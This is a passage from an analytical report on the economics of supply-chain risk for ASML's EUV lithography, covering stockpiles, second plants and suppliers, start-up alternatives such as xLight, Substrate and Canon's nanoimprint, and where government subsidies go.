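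ASML would bear only part of the loss. If its share were €3 billion, it would have reason to spend only €60 million a year, and chipmakers or governments would have to pay for anything more. Insurance does not make up the difference, because ASML says it does not fully insure its risks and that some are uninsurable.

### Stocks and spare plants

If the optics for one machine cost €40 million, a year's supply for 65 machines would cost €2.6 billion. Interest, storage and obsolescence might come to 8% of that a year, or €208 million, so holding the stock would roughly break even.

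Stocks make far more sense for cheap parts. A year's supply of a €50,000 part for the same machines would cost €260,000 a year to hold. If going without the part would also cost €10 billion, the stock would pay for itself even if the chance of losing the supplier for a year were only one in 38,000. It is hard to find out which cheap parts have only one maker, especially in tier 2 and below.

Stockpiling optics would also be slow. ASML can sell every machine it makes, so each set of optics it stored now would delay a sale. If Zeiss could make 10% more than ASML needed, a year's supply would take ten years to build up. By then much of it might be obsolete, since ASML is already developing the successor to the NXE:3800E.

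A second plant for the same supplier might cost €1.5 billion, or €150 million a year in interest and wear. But it protects only against local disasters such as fires. If these account for 1.2 percentage points of the 2% risk, the plant is worth at most €120 million a year, and only if it has enough spare capacity to take over all the work. If both plants are always full, each has a 1.2% chance of a disaster that halves supply. If half the supply is worth half the loss, the expected loss is

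$$2 \times 0.012 \times €5\ \text{billion} = €120\ \text{million a year}$$

the same as with one plant. Two full plants make a total stoppage much less likely, but a partial one more likely.

The best time to add a second site is when the supplier has to expand anyway, because the protection then costs only the extra money needed to build elsewhere. Zeiss is enlarging its Oberkochen site, where it already makes its High-NA optics, so that part of its expansion adds capacity without spreading the risk.

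### Splitting a small market

A second maker of EUV optics might need €5 billion for research, factories and trial production. At 10% a year, that would cost €500 million annually, two and a half times the expected loss. The investment would be worthwhile only if the yearly risk were 5% or more, and it would offer no protection until the new optics worked, perhaps ten years later.

Both makers would then learn more slowly. Suppose Zeiss has made 500 sets of optics, and ASML needs another 100 a year for five years. Zeiss alone would reach 1,000 sets. If the two makers split the orders equally, Zeiss would reach 750 and the newcomer 250. At the aircraft factories' learning rate of 20% per doubling, the labour for each set would be higher than Zeiss's would have been alone:

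$$\text{Zeiss: } \left(\frac{1000}{750}\right)^{0.32} \approx 1.10 \qquad\qquad \text{newcomer: } \left(\frac{1000}{250}\right)^{0.32} \approx 1.56$$

That is 10% more at Zeiss and 56% more at the newcomer. Each company would also make fewer mirrors, and so have fewer chances to find rare faults. Zeiss might invest less, too, if it expected to lose half its orders.

The calculation is very different for a flow controller or an RF generator, because established rivals have already paid for the research. If qualifying a rival's product costs €5 million, the annual cost at 10% is €500,000. A 2% annual chance of a stoppage that costs the toolmaker and its customers €200 million would mean an expected loss of €4 million a year, so the second source is well worth the money. Toolmakers still put off qualifying one because their engineers are busy with new machines, and because the chipmaker, which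 also benefits, has to spend time on the tests.

| Remedy for EUV optics | Yearly cost (illustrative) | Time before it helps | What it fails to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year's stock | €208 million | About ten years to fill, with 10% spare output | Stoppages of more than a year, changes of design |
| A second plant | €150 million | At least four years | Cyberattacks, bankruptcy, export bans, shared tier-2 suppliers |
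| A second maker | €500 million | Ten years or more | Shared tier-2 suppliers |
| Buying the supplier | €120 million, for a €1.5 billion premium at 8% | Under a year once the owner agrees | Fires, lack of capacity, export bans |

Buying a supplier gives the toolmaker control over investment and priorities, but it does not add a second supplier. ASML already owned the clamp factory in Berlin when the factory caught fire, and the light source remained subject to American export law after ASML bought Cymer.

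### What toolmakers do

ASML's rule of "single sourcing, dual competence" is a compromise. The main supplier still gets all the orders and the learning that comes with them, while a second company keeps the ability to make the part. But the second company would need months or years to start production, and its skills may fade without practice.

ASML otherwise puts most of its effort into keeping its existing suppliers healthy. Its annual report describes intensive audits, projects to prepare suppliers for growth, and regular briefings on what customers are likely to order. An audit can reveal that a plant has poor fire protection or no backup power, and fixing either problem costs much less than duplicating the plant. ASML also pays for some suppliers' research when they cannot or will not fund it.

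ASML finances suppliers it cannot replace, such as Zeiss, which gets loans and advance payments. But the gas-panel builders Ichor and Ultra Clean have no guaranteed minimum volume, so they have little reason to pay for spare capacity that would stand idle in most years.

### xLight

The Californian start-up xLight wants to make EUV light with a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator sends electrons through a row of magnets, which make them wiggle and give off light. This would remove the need for Trumpf's laser, the tin droplets and the collector that the tin slowly dirties.

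xLight raised $40 million in July 2025. That December the US Commerce Department signed a letter of intent for up to $150 million, in return for a stake in the company, as Fredly (2025), in *US Investing up to $150 Million in Chip Laser Startup xLight*, reports. The final award came on 2 June 2026 and supports construction of a prototype in Albany, New York, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). Later that month xLight was in talks to raise another $350 million, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*.

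xLight's laser would not compete with ASML's scanner, because the company is designing the prototype to work with machines from ASML or a future rival, according to TechChannel News' *US to invest $150m in xLight for next-generation chip manufacturing*. Until such a rival exists, xLight needs ASML's cooperation to avoid the position of Gigaphoton, which had an EUV source but no scanner to put it in. Zeiss's projection mirrors would remain a chokepoint. xLight claims it can reach wavelengths as short as 2 nanometres, Dina reports, but Zeiss's coatings reflect well only near 13.5 nanometres, so much shorter wavelengths would also require new mirrors.

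xLight's design also creates a new weak point. One laser outside the fab would feed several scanners, according to Converge Digest's *xLight lands $150M CHIPS award for EUV laser*. If it fed ten, and each helped produce $650 million in wafers a year, every day without light would hold up about $18 million of production. A chipmaker would probably want a second accelerator as a backup, which would make the system much more expensive.

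### Substrate

Substrate, a more ambitious start-up in San Francisco, is developing a scanner that prints with X-rays from a particle accelerator, and it plans to build its own fabs around it. *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company wants to cut the cost of an advanced wafer from an estimated $100,000 to below $10,000 by the end of the decade. Its backers, which include In-Q-Tel, a non-profit fund that invests in technology for the US government, valued the company at $1 billion, according to *Semiconductor Startup Substrate Secures $100M at $1B Valuation* (Velazquez, 2025).

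Substrate has published images of contact holes spaced 30 nanometres apart. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* says this would beat a single exposure on a standard EUV machine, if the images show laboratory results, not a simulation. Even laboratory images would not show how fast the machine works, how well it lines up layers or how often it breaks down. Nikon's EUV machine printed good patterns in 2009 but never reached the market.

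The $100 million that Substrate raised would pay for about a week of ASML's research and development, which cost €4.7 billion in 2025. ASML needed 13 years to get from its first prototypes in research centres to commercial chips, so Substrate's target for the end of the decade looks very optimistic. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, is also sceptical and notes that the company has no product for sale.

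If Substrate succeeded, its fabs could do without ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf for the layers it prints with X-rays. They would still need etch and deposition tools, which contain the same valves and flow controllers. If Substrate kept its scanners for itself, it would compete with TSMC and Samsung, which would still have only ASML to buy from.

### Canon's nanoimprint

Canon's nanoimprint machine, the *FPA-1200NZ2C*, stamps patterns onto the wafer instead of projecting them, so it needs neither Zeiss's mirrors nor an EUV light source. An inkjet system puts tiny drops of resist on the wafer, and the machine presses a patterned mask, called a template, into them. Ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the machine lifts the template off. The minimum line width is 14 nanometres.

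Nanoimprint has taken a long time to get this far. Canon (2017) says it began developing the technology in 2004 and provided a machine to Toshiba Memory, a Japanese chipmaker, in 2017. Canon launched the product in October 2023. A year later it announced a machine for the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium. *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool* (van Gerven, 2024) calls this the first official sale. In December 2025 no contract chipmaker had committed to using nanoimprint in volume production, according to 3DTested's *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates*. Canon has since adapted the method to flatten wafers between steps, which is easier than printing circuits.

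The main difficulty is that the template touches the wafer. A speck of dust can damage the template, which then prints the same fault in every field until someone notices. The template's pattern also has to be as fine as the finished one. A 1-nanometre error on a standard EUV mask shrinks to 0.25 nanometres on the wafer, but an error on a template stays the same size. SemiAnalysis sees no clear way round the practical problems, although it expects the method to suit some products.

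Templates could become another chokepoint, because they wear out and few companies can make them. Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), which works with Canon, has developed a template with 10-nanometre lines. DNP plans to start mass production in 2027 and hopes for sales of 4 billion yen in the 2030 financial year. Bits&Chips' *DNP unveils 10 nm nanoimprint template for next-gen chip production* converts this to about €22 million, roughly a tenth of the price of one EUV machine. DNP says its template could replace only a portion of the EUV process, and its sales target suggests it expects a small market.

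Other approaches are at an earlier stage. Lace, a Norwegian start-up founded in 2023, has raised $40 million to print with a beam of helium atoms instead of light, according to Tom's Hardware's *Norwegian start-up raises $40 million for helium atom beam lithography*.

### Where public money goes

Governments have spent far more on chip factories than on the companies that make parts for chipmaking tools. Besides xLight's $150 million, the US Commerce Department announced up to $32 million for Corning to make more of the glass used in lithography optics and masks, and up to $18 million for Edwards toward a dry pump factory in New York State. The three awards total up to $200 million. The department promised TSMC's Arizona fabs $6.6 billion, 33 times as much.

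The smaller awards, to Corning and Edwards, are the safer investments because they add capacity for products that toolmakers and fabs already use. xLight could have a larger effect if it succeeds, but its laser has not yet run in a fab.

European aid for factories has also gone mainly to chipmakers, including €5 billion for a TSMC-led fab in Dresden. Suppliers of tool parts have benefited more from research funding. In 2018 the European Commission allowed four countries to give up to €1.75 billion to a microelectronics programme with about 30 participants, including Zeiss, Europe's existing optics maker. The programme helped Zeiss improve its products but did not create a second optics maker.

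Japan can subsidise factories for chipmaking equipment and parts under its economic security law of 2022. In 2025 a group led by the state-backed Japan Investment Corporation also bought Shinko Electric, one of the leading makers of electrostatic chucks, for roughly 700 billion yen ($4.7 billion). Shinko's main business is chip packaging, so chucks were probably not the reason for the purchase. The deal keeps Shinko under Japanese ownership but does not give toolmakers another chuck supplier.

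A government that wanted more second sources could pay for qualification instead. If qualifying an existing rival's part costs $5 million, xLight's award would have covered 30 parts. Toolmakers would have to say which parts most need a second supplier, and chipmakers would have to make time on their production lines for the tests.
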